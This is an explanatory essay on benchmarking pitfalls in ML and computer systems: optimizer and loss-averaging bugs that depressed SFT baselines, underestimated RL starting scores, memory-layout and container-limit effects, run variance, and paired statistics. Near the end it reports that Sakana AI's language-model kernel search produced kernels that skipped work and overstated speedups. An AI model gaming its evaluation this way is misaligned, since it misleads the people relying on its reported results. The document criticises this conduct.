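An earlier attempt to repair the same code introduced the bug in September 2024. DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* corrected the numbering of the micro-batches and changed the condition for copying gradients. Someone pointed out the new fault in a comment on that change, according to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, the repair that Limozin submitted in 2026. By then the fault had been in the library for about a year and a half. A later repair, DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*, removed a related fault that silently discarded every gradient except the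 last under a different combination of settings.

The other bug was an averaging error in OpenRLHF, the program Yan et al. used for SFT. The loss for a batch should be the average over all tokens in the worked solutions. OpenRLHF instead averaged the loss within each part of the batch and then averaged those averages, which gives the wrong result if the parts differ in length. Suppose one part has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1. The true average is (10 × 2 + 90 × 1) / 100 = 1.1, but the average of the two averages is (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5. Each token in the short part counts nine times as much as one in the long part, so the model learns too much from short solutions and too little from long ones.

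The shortcut is harmless during pretraining because developers pack the text into pieces of equal length. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), worked solutions vary in length, so the error affects almost every update. The remedy is to add everything up before dividing, as Smith recommended for running times in 1988.

The optimizer bug weakened only the SFT baselines. The researchers had built the mixed-policy methods in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, but had trained the baselines with other software. The averaging bug was less one-sided, because early versions of verl had it too, and Limozin and colleagues had to fix it in the code for LUFFY and ReLIFT.

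Several papers had reported similar scores for SFT, but these scores were not fully independent. *Prefix-RFT* took its SFT baselines from the LUFFY paper, and *ReLIFT* used Llama-Factory, which contains the averaging bug and can also be affected by the optimizer bug. Repeated results are weaker evidence if they come from the same software, and a copied number adds no evidence.

### What the repairs changed

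To measure the effect of each bug, Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on about 46,000 problems with solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1. They trained it three times in each configuration and averaged the scores on five mathematics benchmarks and one general knowledge benchmark.

| SFT configuration | Average score, % | Standard deviation over three runs |
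|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Averaging bug repaired | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimizer bug repaired | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

Nearly all of the 5.7-point improvement came from the optimizer repair. Limozin and colleagues credit the averaging repair with a further 0.6 points, but a gain that small could be chance with only three runs per configuration. The averaging repair did make the loss fluctuate less during training.

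The close agreement between the repaired OpenRLHF and verl is strong evidence that 54% is about right, since different people wrote the two programs. Comparing independently written programs is also the only kind of check available here. In the GPU comparison, Intel's researchers could use memory speed to estimate roughly how fast a well-written program should run. Nobody can calculate from first principles what a fine-tuned model should score on a mathematics benchmark, so 48% looked as plausible as 54%. Checking is also more expensive. The one-thread PageRank program fits on half a page and runs on a laptop, whereas the SFT and RL experiments ran on 16 high-end GPUs.

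Poor tuning can also weaken a baseline, even without a bug. The SFT baseline in *SRFT* used a learning rate one-tenth of that used for LUFFY and ReLIFT, and batches twice as large. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model. Limozin and colleagues got an average of 48.3% on the same six benchmarks with these settings, and 53.8% with the settings for LUFFY and ReLIFT. Tuning alone made a difference of 5.5 points, almost as much as both bugs together.

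SRFT averages 55.9% on these benchmarks, so its lead over SFT falls from 7.6 points to 2.1. SRFT's developers had reported a smaller lead of 6.2 points, because their baseline scored 49.7%. Even then, about two thirds of the lead came from the baseline's settings.

This is the same mechanism as in the graphics-chip studies. Researchers will try several learning rates for their own method, but they have less reason to do so for the one they hope to beat.

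Limozin and colleagues then added RL to the corrected SFT and compared the result with all five mixed-policy methods. The table gives average scores in percent. "Rerun" marks their reproductions of other people's methods, and the remaining mixed-policy scores come from the original papers.

| Method | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Science and general knowledge, same model | Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B |
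|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 (rerun: 46.3) | 57.8 (rerun: 58.0) | 14.4 (rerun) |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 (rerun) | 59.5 (rerun: 56.2) | 15.6 (rerun) |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

In mathematics, the corrected two-stage method scores 3.8 points higher than the best mixed-policy method with the Qwen model and 22.2 points higher with Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model. The gap is larger with Llama because it had much less mathematical ability before this training. After SFT, Llama began RL solving about 60% of its training problems, so RL had many successes to reinforce. Under LUFFY and ReLIFT, it started near zero and never got above 30%.

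The exact size of these leads is uncertain. Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each, because of the cost, and their LUFFY scored 3.8 points lower in mathematics than its developers had reported. Their rerun may therefore have put LUFFY at a disadvantage. Corrected SFT alone leads LUFFY by 5.9 points in the rerun but by only 2.1 points against the published score. The 3.8-point lead over SRFT relies on a number from another paper, a kind of comparison that Fayolle and colleagues counted as an error in their survey of attack papers. The Llama figures for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT come from tests with a simpler prompt, which earlier researchers had chosen because Llama couldn't follow the full one, although it could after correct SFT.

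SRFT also remains ahead on science and general knowledge, by 2.6 points. These tests are out-of-distribution, meaning their questions differ in kind from the training problems. SFT alone did worst on them. It scored 24.6% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, and only RL raised the score to 40.6%.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Limozin and colleagues estimate that LUFFY requires 6.65 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and ReLIFT 8.76 × 10¹⁹. A shortened version of the two-stage method, with 50 steps of RL instead of 500, requires only 3.63 × 10¹⁹ and still averages 55.6% in mathematics. The score of 57.0% comes from the full 500 steps, which require about 14.5 × 10¹⁹ operations by the same formula, more than twice as many as LUFFY. So 55.6% is the better figure for comparing methods that use similar amounts of computation, and it is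 2.4 points above SRFT's score.

Even with these caveats, the original comparisons are unreliable, because the two-stage baseline's score was too low by more than most of the differences between the five methods. Limozin and colleagues point out that mixed-policy training might still help a model that has already had proper SFT. None of the papers tested this, because they presented their methods as replacements for the two stages. Limozin and colleagues also couldn't verify how ReLIFT's and HPT's developers had set up SFT, and they tested only two small models trained on mathematics.

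### Mixed-policy research after the correction

The developers of the five methods do not appear to have answered the criticism in public. Other researchers have continued to compare new work with these methods, with some difficulty. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (May 2026) has no rerun of SRFT from the original code because the link to the code had expired. Training kept collapsing with another group's version. A small model released by SRFT's developers did far worse than the paper's own method, perhaps because of a low learning rate. These problems make it harder to check the published SRFT score, the strongest competing mathematics result in the table above.

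*MOER* (October 2026) introduces another mixed-policy method. Its test on a larger, 14-billion-parameter model compares the method only with LUFFY, which scores 44.8% against the new method's 45.9%. LUFFY's training collapsed midway through this test. The paper counts this as a stability advantage for the new method, but a collapse can also be a sign that the competitor's settings don't suit the model. A two-stage baseline would have been more informative.

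Other recent work suggests that, more generally, researchers comparing SFT with RL have put less effort into SFT. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalize to unfamiliar problems better than RL when it has a carefully mixed data set and as many generated solutions as RL gets. Many researchers believe that SFT makes models memorize while RL teaches them to generalize, but the paper finds that this depends heavily on the source and amount of SFT data.

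### Seven papers with low starting scores

A baseline can also be too low because researchers test it badly. In most RL studies the baseline is the model before RL, and its score depends on the test setup. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu took the baseline scores reported in seven widely shared papers on RL for reasoning and compared them with scores for the same models from the models' developers or an independent, standardized evaluation. In most of the papers the reported baseline was significantly lower, and in quite a few cases even the score after RL was lower than the developer's or independent score for the model before RL.

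The differences can arise because an untrained model solves a problem correctly but writes the answer in a form that the grading program doesn't recognize, or because it runs out of tokens before it finishes. RL rewards the model only if the program accepts its answer, so training teaches it to use the right form and stay within the limit. Its score then rises even if its mathematical ability hasn't improved. Chandak and colleagues argue that a better prompt, a better grading program, the recommended settings or a few worked examples in the prompt could produce similar gains without training. In AI evaluation terms, the researchers had not fully elicited the untrained model's ability.

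One of the seven papers, "Spurious Rewards", had attracted attention for reporting that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when it was trained with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether an answer was right. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, the model gained 21.4 points with random rewards and 24.6 points with rewards for wrong answers, compared with 28.8 points with rewards for correct answers. The paper also noted that the effect often disappeared with other families of models.

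The paper reported a starting score of about 49% for the model, which had scored 64.3% in the standardized evaluation. If the scores after training are right, random rewards improved the model by only about 6 points (49 + 21.4 − 64.3), and correct rewards by about 13.5.

A commenter in an online discussion of the critique objected that the better test setup might add 15 points to every score, including the scores after training, in which case the gain from random rewards would still be 21.4 points. Checking this would require testing the model before and after training in the same setup, but Chandak and colleagues had taken the two scores from different setups.

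They agreed that such a test would be better, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' authors had not released the trained models. They also cited two other papers that had measured starting scores of 63.6% and 64.8%. Their main point was that if different test settings can raise a model's accuracy, higher accuracy after RL doesn't show that the model reasons better. They then seem to have accepted the commenter's milder conclusion that the papers provide too little evidence for confidence in their claims. The evidence supports that conclusion, because a starting score that is too low makes a gain uncertain but doesn't show that the gain is zero.

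*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that many studies give the trained model and the baseline different budgets during testing, which can make training look more effective than it is.

Later experiments have examined the random-reward result without relying on the disputed starting score. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO, a common RL algorithm, on a very simple problem with two choices that are equally good on average. Training shifted the model toward whichever choice it already favored. Random rewards can therefore strengthen a model's existing tendencies, which would raise its score if those tendencies are already good. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, likewise connect the conflicting findings about RL to how well a model already suits the task.

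Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5 had already seen some of the benchmark problems. They generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in its training data and used them to repeat the comparison of accurate, random and incorrect rewards. Only accurate rewards steadily improved the model beyond its original ability.

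## Details of the setup that change the score

In the RL papers with low starting scores, the problems came from settings that most AI researchers know to matter, such as the prompt and the length limit. Other details seem too trivial to report but can still reverse a comparison. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) showed this in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* for the ordinary question of whether a compiler setting makes programs faster.

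### Link order and environment size

At optimization level O3, the C compiler gcc applies all the optimizations of level O2 and adds more, so one would expect it to produce faster programs. Mytkowicz and colleagues tested this on the 12 C programs in SPEC's 2006 suite. They divided each program's running time at O2 by its time at O3, so a result above 1 meant that O3 was faster. They then repeated the measurement while changing two details that don't affect what a program computes.

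One detail was link order. A large program consists of many files, which the compiler translates separately and a tool called the linker joins in the order the programmer lists them. The other detail was the size of the Unix environment, a block of text that the operating system passes to every program when it starts. The environment includes the user's name. *How Not to Measure Computer System Performance* (2014) gives the example of two people who could get different running times from the same program on the same machine because one has a longer username.

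Across 33 link orders, O3 made one program, a version of the Perl interpreter, anywhere from about 7% slower to 8% faster. Adding text to an environment variable that the programs never used had a similar effect. In the most extreme case, O3 made a program 12% slower with one environment size and 9% faster with another. The table gives the results for all 12 programs on an Intel Core 2 processor.

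| Detail changed | Compiler | Programs for which O3 could look better or worse than O2 | Median gap between best and worst result, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link order | gcc | 5 of 12 | 2 |
| Link order | Intel's | 10 of 12 | 3 |
| Environment size | gcc | 4 of 12 | 1 |
| Environment size | Intel's | 6 of 12 | 0.6 |

On an older processor, the Pentium 4, the median gaps with gcc were 8 points for link order and 4 for environment size.

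These differences were systematic. Mytkowicz and colleagues ran each program five times at each level in every setup, and the repeated runs agreed closely. Repeating the experiment with the same link order would therefore have given the same misleading answer.

Both details matter because they change where code and data sit in memory. A processor reads memory in blocks of fixed size, and many of its shortcuts depend on where code and data lie relative to the edges of those blocks. Link order moves the code. On a simulated processor, one compression program ran faster when a frequently repeated loop fitted into a single block, because the processor could then reuse the loop's instructions without fetching them again. The environment sits in memory before the stack, where a program keeps its temporary variables, so a longer environment shifts those variables. For the Perl program, the frequency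 of one kind of delay in reading from memory differed tenfold between the slowest and fastest environment sizes.

Nobody could have predicted which setup would favor O3. Its advantage rose and fell as the environment grew, and the best link order for one processor was not the best for the other. The O2 and O3 versions always ran with the same environment size, but this didn't help, because a given memory layout can happen to suit one version better.

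Mytkowicz and colleagues then reviewed 133 papers from four leading conferences in 2007 and 2008. Of these, 88 had a section on evaluation, and none dealt adequately with this kind of bias. The median speedup they reported was 10%, no larger than the swings that memory layout had caused in some single programs. Most of the papers used several programs, but averaging across programs doesn't necessarily remove the bias. The average speedup over the 12 SPEC programs still varied by 7% across 66 setups. Readers of the papers had no way to tell whether a result was wrong, and the review doesn't settle that for any particular result, because the researchers didn't repeat the experiments.

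### Randomizing the setup and testing for causes

One remedy is to measure in many setups and average the results. Mytkowicz and colleagues combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes and ran the Perl program three times in each of the 484 setups. On average, O3 made the program 0.7% faster, with a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points. The optimization helps this program, but by far less than the 8% measured with a lucky link order.

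*Stabilizer*, a tool from 2013, automatically randomizes a program's memory layout by repeatedly moving its code and data while it runs. With this randomization, the difference in speed between compiler optimization levels O2 and O3 was indistinguishable from noise across the whole SPEC CPU2006 suite.

The other remedy is causal analysis, in which researchers change only the suspected cause and check whether the effect changes as expected. Mytkowicz and colleagues suspected that environment size affected speed by moving the stack. They kept the stack's starting address constant, and for 11 of the 12 programs O3's advantage stopped depending on environment size. The exception was the Perl program, which copies the environment into another part of memory when it starts. When they kept the position of that part constant too, most of the remaining effect disappeared.

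Randomization covers only the details that someone thinks to vary. *How Not to Measure Computer System Performance* describes ten builds of one Java system from the same source code. The builds should have been equally fast, but they differed by up to 7% because of a bug that had been in the software for more than ten years.

### Memory limits on a coding benchmark

The computer has little influence on a multiple-choice test of an AI model, but it matters more when testing an agent, which has to install software and run programs on it. Each task in Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line work that McFadyen and colleagues also used, consists of an instruction, a test script and a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and programs (Epoch AI, *Terminal-Bench*). The specification also sets each task's resources, which in version 2.1 range from one to four processor cores,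 2 to 8 GB of memory, and 10 minutes to 3 hours and 20 minutes of working time, according to *A²E* (2026).

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

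The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced the memory specification. Software that runs containers reserves a guaranteed amount of memory for each one in advance and kills any container that exceeds a hard limit. Anthropic had set both the guaranteed amount and the limit to the specified amount, so if a task's specification was 4 GB, a momentary rise to 4.1 GB would end the attempt. The leaderboard's hosting provider let containers exceed the specification briefly. Both Anthropic and the provider could truthfully have reported that they followed the specification.

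Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six configurations, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. With a hard limit of three times the specification, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The score rose by only about 2 points because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway, and that rise could easily be chance (p = 0.40). With no limit, errors fell to 0.5% and the score was 6 points higher than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

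Going from three times the specification to no limit had a different effect from the first step. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the gain, so the rest must come from attempts that would not have ended in an infrastructure error. Anthropic attributes this to agents now being able to use methods that need a lot of memory.

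One task, for example, involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing many Python data science packages. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. A tight limit therefore rewards methods that use little memory, while a generous one also gives credit for methods that use a lot. Both are reasonable to test, but the two scores measure somewhat different abilities.

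*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) supports the finding with other models. It reports that removing the time and memory limits raised pass@1 on Terminal-Bench 2 by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a handful of tasks. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so each is worth 1.1 points. The effect is smaller where tasks need less memory. Anthropic found that five times the memory raised the score on 227 software repairs from SWE-bench by 1.54 points.

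As with link order, an unreported detail shifts the result every time the experiment is repeated. But Mytkowicz and colleagues always compared O2 and O3 in the same setup, and the verdict could still reverse from one setup to another. Anthropic showed that one model's score could shift by more than the gap between neighboring places on a leaderboard, which is enough to make comparisons across different setups unreliable. The Bayesian network task suggests that two models could change places even when both run under the same limit, but Anthropic published no such reversal.

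Link order and memory limits also need different remedies. No single link order is correct, so it makes sense to average over many. Averaging over memory limits would mix two tests, so it is better to choose a limit and state it, as with a token budget. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit, set far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two settings differ by no more than chance would explain.

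The benchmark's maintainers later repaired 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1, released in May (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Eight of these had too few resources for at least one valid approach, and nine depended on outside software that had changed since the benchmark was built. Together, the repairs raised the score of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, by 12.1%. For version 4.0, the maintainers followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit. The maintainers also treat any change in an agent's resources as a new major version, so evaluators have to run their models again.

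### Attempts that end in an error

Evaluators also have to decide how to score an attempt that ends in an error. *Accelerate Bench* leaves out runs that an outside service interrupted, but scores a run as usual if the agent itself used up the memory. This seems right for a benchmark about making software efficient, where managing memory is part of the job.

Leaving out failed runs can bias the results if the failures are not spread evenly across tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of Terminal-Bench, excludes infrastructure failures, about 27% of the original attempts, from its breakdown of results. If long tasks fail this way more often, the remaining attempts are at easier tasks, on average, than those in the full benchmark.

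Models in the same comparison are sometimes scored on different tasks. Claude Opus 5.5's average on *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) covers only 10 of the 20 tasks because its provider's safety filter stopped the others. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran two of its models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A model that solves 70% of those 477 tasks would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it solves.

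### The same agent run ten times

An agent's score also varies between runs of the same setup. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. They tested 12 configurations, combining three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. (Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one.) They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

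Across ten runs, the scores spanned 2.2 points in the steadiest configuration and 6.0 points in the least steady. These ranges slightly overstate the problem for someone comparing two runs, because the range tends to grow with the number of runs. The standard deviation is more useful for that comparison, and its median was 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). If a researcher ran the same agent twice, the second run would score at least 2 points higher about one time in six.

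A model's score can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. One model's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at this setting. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware and with how a server groups requests. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

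Bjarnason and colleagues show how a single token can affect the outcome. In two runs at temperature 0, a model wrote the same 93 tokens about a repair to Django, a web framework. It then searched for a particular piece of code in one run and looked through the source code more generally in the other. The first run put the new code in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded. Agents may take many such steps, so a small early difference can grow.

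A low temperature can also change what a model can do. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0, and the score was no steadier at 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation for a similar reason.

More runs reduce the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs 9 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point difference, and 36 runs for a 1-point difference. Their three models solved between about 16% and 64% of the tasks. The variation should be smaller for a model that solves nearly everything, because a task it always solves adds none.

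The variation can be larger on smaller benchmarks. *AgBench* (2026) has 60 tasks, and the number solved varied by up to 6, or 10 percentage points, across three runs of the same configuration. On *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the software started in the same state each time. Single runs are still common, partly because each run is expensive. *RSIBench-Infra* (November 2026) gives each agent up to eight hours per task and reports one run.

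### Seeds, decoding settings and hardware

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, examined the same problem in mathematics tests by running nine models with 20 random seeds each. A seed is the starting number for the random choice of tokens, so changing it gives a new set of answers from the same model. On AIME'24, a competition test with only 30 problems, scores varied by up to 15 points between seeds. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few lucky answers can produce a difference that large.

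Hochlehnert and colleagues also changed the decoding settings, which control how the model picks tokens. Changing the temperature shifted average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top_p, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens, shifted them by up to 8. They therefore recommend finding the best settings for each model instead of using the same ones for all. As with memory limits, a shared setting can favor one model.

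Hardware also affected scores. The same model's score on AIME'24 varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, even when averaged over several seeds. The researchers also tested two models with two evaluation programs. One model scored 26.6% with both programs, and the other scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. That 4.5-point gap is weak evidence that the programs differ, since it comes from three runs of 30 problems.

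A retest under standard conditions did not reproduce some published gains. The reported gains for Open-RS, a group of small models trained with RL, were 10 to 15% on several mathematics tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the three Open-RS models ten times each on AIME'24 and got average scores of 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the model that Open-RS was trained from. Another RL-trained model, DeepScaleR, did improve in the retest, scoring 37.0% on AIME'24 and also gaining on other tests.

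### How large a lead has to be

Van der Kouwe and colleagues found that most security papers gave no indication of how much their measurements varied. For a share of tasks solved, anyone can calculate a first estimate from the score and the number of tasks. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks in one attempt each, Miller gives the standard error as

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error of a 70% score on 500 tasks is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or about 2.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 66% to 74%. With Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, the standard error at the same score would be 4.9 points.

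The formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of similar tasks. This makes sense if the goal is to measure how well a model repairs software in general, and not just how it does on these 500 repairs.

A comparison between two models can be more precise if both attempt the same tasks. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Model B succeeds | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
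| **Model A succeeds** | 315 | 40 |
| **Model A fails** | 30 | 115 |

Model A solves 355 tasks (71%) and model B solves 345 (69%), so A leads by 2 points. If the models had attempted different sets of tasks, the standard errors of their scores (2.0 and 2.1 points) would combine to give the lead a standard error of about √(2.0² + 2.1²), or 2.9 points.

But the models attempted the same tasks and got the same result on 430 of them, so those tasks don't show which model is better. A paired comparison uses the difference on each task, which is +1 for 40 tasks, −1 for 30 and 0 for the rest. The average difference is 10/500 = 0.02. Its variance is the average of the squared differences minus the square of the average, or 70/500 − 0.02² = 0.1396. The standard error is therefore √(0.1396 / 500) = 0.0167, or about 1.7 points.

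Pairing reduces the standard error by more than 40%, but model A's lead is still only 1.2 standard errors. The 95% interval runs from −1.3 to +5.3 points, so the data are compatible with model B being slightly better. For the interval to exclude zero, model A would need to win about 44 of the 70 disagreements, which is a lead of 3.6 points.

The two models in this example agree more than most pairs do. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. For a benchmark of 500 tasks and scores around 70%, that standard error is 2.0 points, which corresponds to about 105 tasks on which the two models disagree. Readers can use this as a rough check when a leaderboard publishes only total scores. A proper paired comparison requires each model's result on every task,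 which Wang asks leaderboards to release.

Two complications make the simple formula too optimistic. First, questions may be related, as in MGSM, a test that presents the same 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a problem is likely to get it wrong in more than one language, so the 2,500 questions contain less information than 2,500 separate problems would. Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points after allowing for this, compared with 0.86 from the usual calculation. Second, a leaderboard involves many comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses this problem. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still appear to differ significantly at the 5% level.

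### What more runs can and cannot correct

Wang distinguishes two kinds of random error. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, some of which happen to suit one model. Averaging over many runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise, because every run uses the same questions.

Extra runs help more when prediction noise is large relative to data noise. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question reduce the variance of one model's score by a third compared with one answer, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. Extra runs help more when comparing closely related models, because such models tend to do well on the same questions, which reduces data noise. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point,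 Wang found that data noise was about a sixth as large as prediction noise.

The run counts from Bjarnason and colleagues account only for prediction noise, the variation between runs on the same tasks. Nine runs per agent may be enough to show that one agent is 2 points better on these 500 repair tasks, but a claim about software repair in general must also account for data noise, the variation due to which tasks were sampled.

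Adding runs or questions does not remove a bias like the one in Epoch AI's test of hosting companies. Suppose that a memory limit lowers a model's score by 3 points and that single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The typical error in the average of *K* runs, compared with the score without the limit, is √(3² + 1.5²/*K*). This is 3.4 points for one run and 3.0 for nine, and it never falls below 3. But more runs make the result look more trustworthy, because they narrow the 95% interval based on run-to-run variation. For one run, the interval extends 2.9 points in each direction and includes the unrestricted score about half the time. For nine runs, it extends 1.0 point and almost never includes that score.

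Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analyzed data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of model answers, and found that 95% intervals that ignored variation in the setup included the right value less often as the amount of data grew. In tests that used AI models as judges, including one on safety, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than standard errors that accounted for choices such as the judge and the prompt wording.

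Repeating a benchmark can reduce a bias only if the setup changes between runs, as it did in the 484 setups for the Perl program. Evaluators can vary details that have no correct value, such as the exact wording of a prompt or the time of day. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates seem to change with the time of day, perhaps because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy. It has not measured the effect, but it suggests running public coding benchmarks on several days.

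It also advises readers to be skeptical of leads below 3 points on agent benchmarks until they know that the setups match. This allowance for differences in setup is in addition to the one for chance. In the 500-task example, model A needed a lead of more than 3 points even if both models had run under identical conditions.

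## Scores that measure something other than what they are said to measure

A score may not measure what its name suggests, even when the setup is documented and the test is run many times. *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* (Luu, 2026) gives an example from a popular online table of computer speeds, which programmers use for rough estimates. The table lists 20 nanoseconds as the latency of a random memory read, which is the delay between requesting a piece of data and receiving it. Luu's friend Jamie Brandon expected about 100 nanoseconds, so he looked at the code behind the number.

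Code meant to measure memory latency can measure throughput instead. Suppose it reads many memory locations in random order and divides the total time by the number of reads. If no read depends on the result of another, the processor can start several before the first has finished. If each read takes 100 nanoseconds and five are always in progress, one finishes every 20 nanoseconds, so the result is 20 nanoseconds even though the latency is 100. To measure latency, the programmer has to make each read depend on the one before it, so that the reads cannot overlap.

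Brandon noticed the mistake only because he had a rough idea of the right answer. Another number in the table, 8 GiB per second for reading a file from solid-state drives, is higher than the hardware allows. According to Google's documentation, the machine's eight drives can together deliver at most 5,000 MiB per second, or about 4.9 GiB. The test keeps rereading one file, so after the first pass the computer can supply the data from memory.

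### A compiler tuned to one program

A well-designed benchmark can also mislead if developers adapt their product to it. In February 2024, SPEC added a note to many published results for its 2017 suites, mostly from servers with Intel processors. SPEC wrote that Intel's compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one program, xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into web pages and other formats. SPEC left the results in its database but will not publish new ones that use this optimization.

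The note gives no total. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) gives an early count, and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* gives a higher one. Tom's Hardware also cites an estimate that the optimization could raise the overall score for integer programs by 9%. That score is the geometric mean of the scores for ten programs, so xalancbmk would have to run about 2.4 times as fast to raise it that much on its own (1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.37).

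A comparison in ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* fits this explanation. A newer Intel processor, with almost the same core design and a higher clock speed, was faster than its predecessor on nine of the ten programs. It was slower only on xalancbmk, and its tester had used a later compiler without the optimization. The comparison uses only two results, from different servers, but a general difference between the servers would probably have affected more than one program.

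The recorded times were accurate and the program's output had passed SPEC's check, but the results were misleading as evidence about other programs. Under SPEC's (2020) rules for the 2017 suites, publishing a result also means claiming that the methods behind it speed up "a class of programs larger than the SPEC CPU 2017 suites". SPEC concedes that it is sometimes hard to tell an optimization that happens to help a benchmark from one that targets only that benchmark. Its note on the Intel results doesn't describe the optimization, so outsiders cannot judge how narrow it was.

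The rules for SPEC's 2026 suites ban any "benchmark special". ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers* quotes SPEC's test for one, which is whether the method reasonably applies to independently written code. Compiler developers may still look for better ways to translate the suite's algorithms, since other programs use those algorithms too.

### Graphics programs that skipped the work

An automated search can exploit a test using only the score, whereas compiler engineers have to study a benchmark program to target it. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write kernels (small programs that run on a graphics chip) and repeatedly try to make them faster. Sakana AI compared their speed with that of PyTorch, a widely used library with its own kernels for common AI operations. The tasks came from KernelBench, a benchmark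 of 250 operations and small neural networks written in PyTorch.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported speedups of up to 381 times. The median over all 250 tasks was only 1.34 times, but the announcement emphasized speedups of 10 to 100 times, as the newsletter Import AI (2025) noted.

Users who tried Sakana's kernels soon objected. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of TechCrunch's report. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice and got "wildly different results", which should have made the company suspicious.

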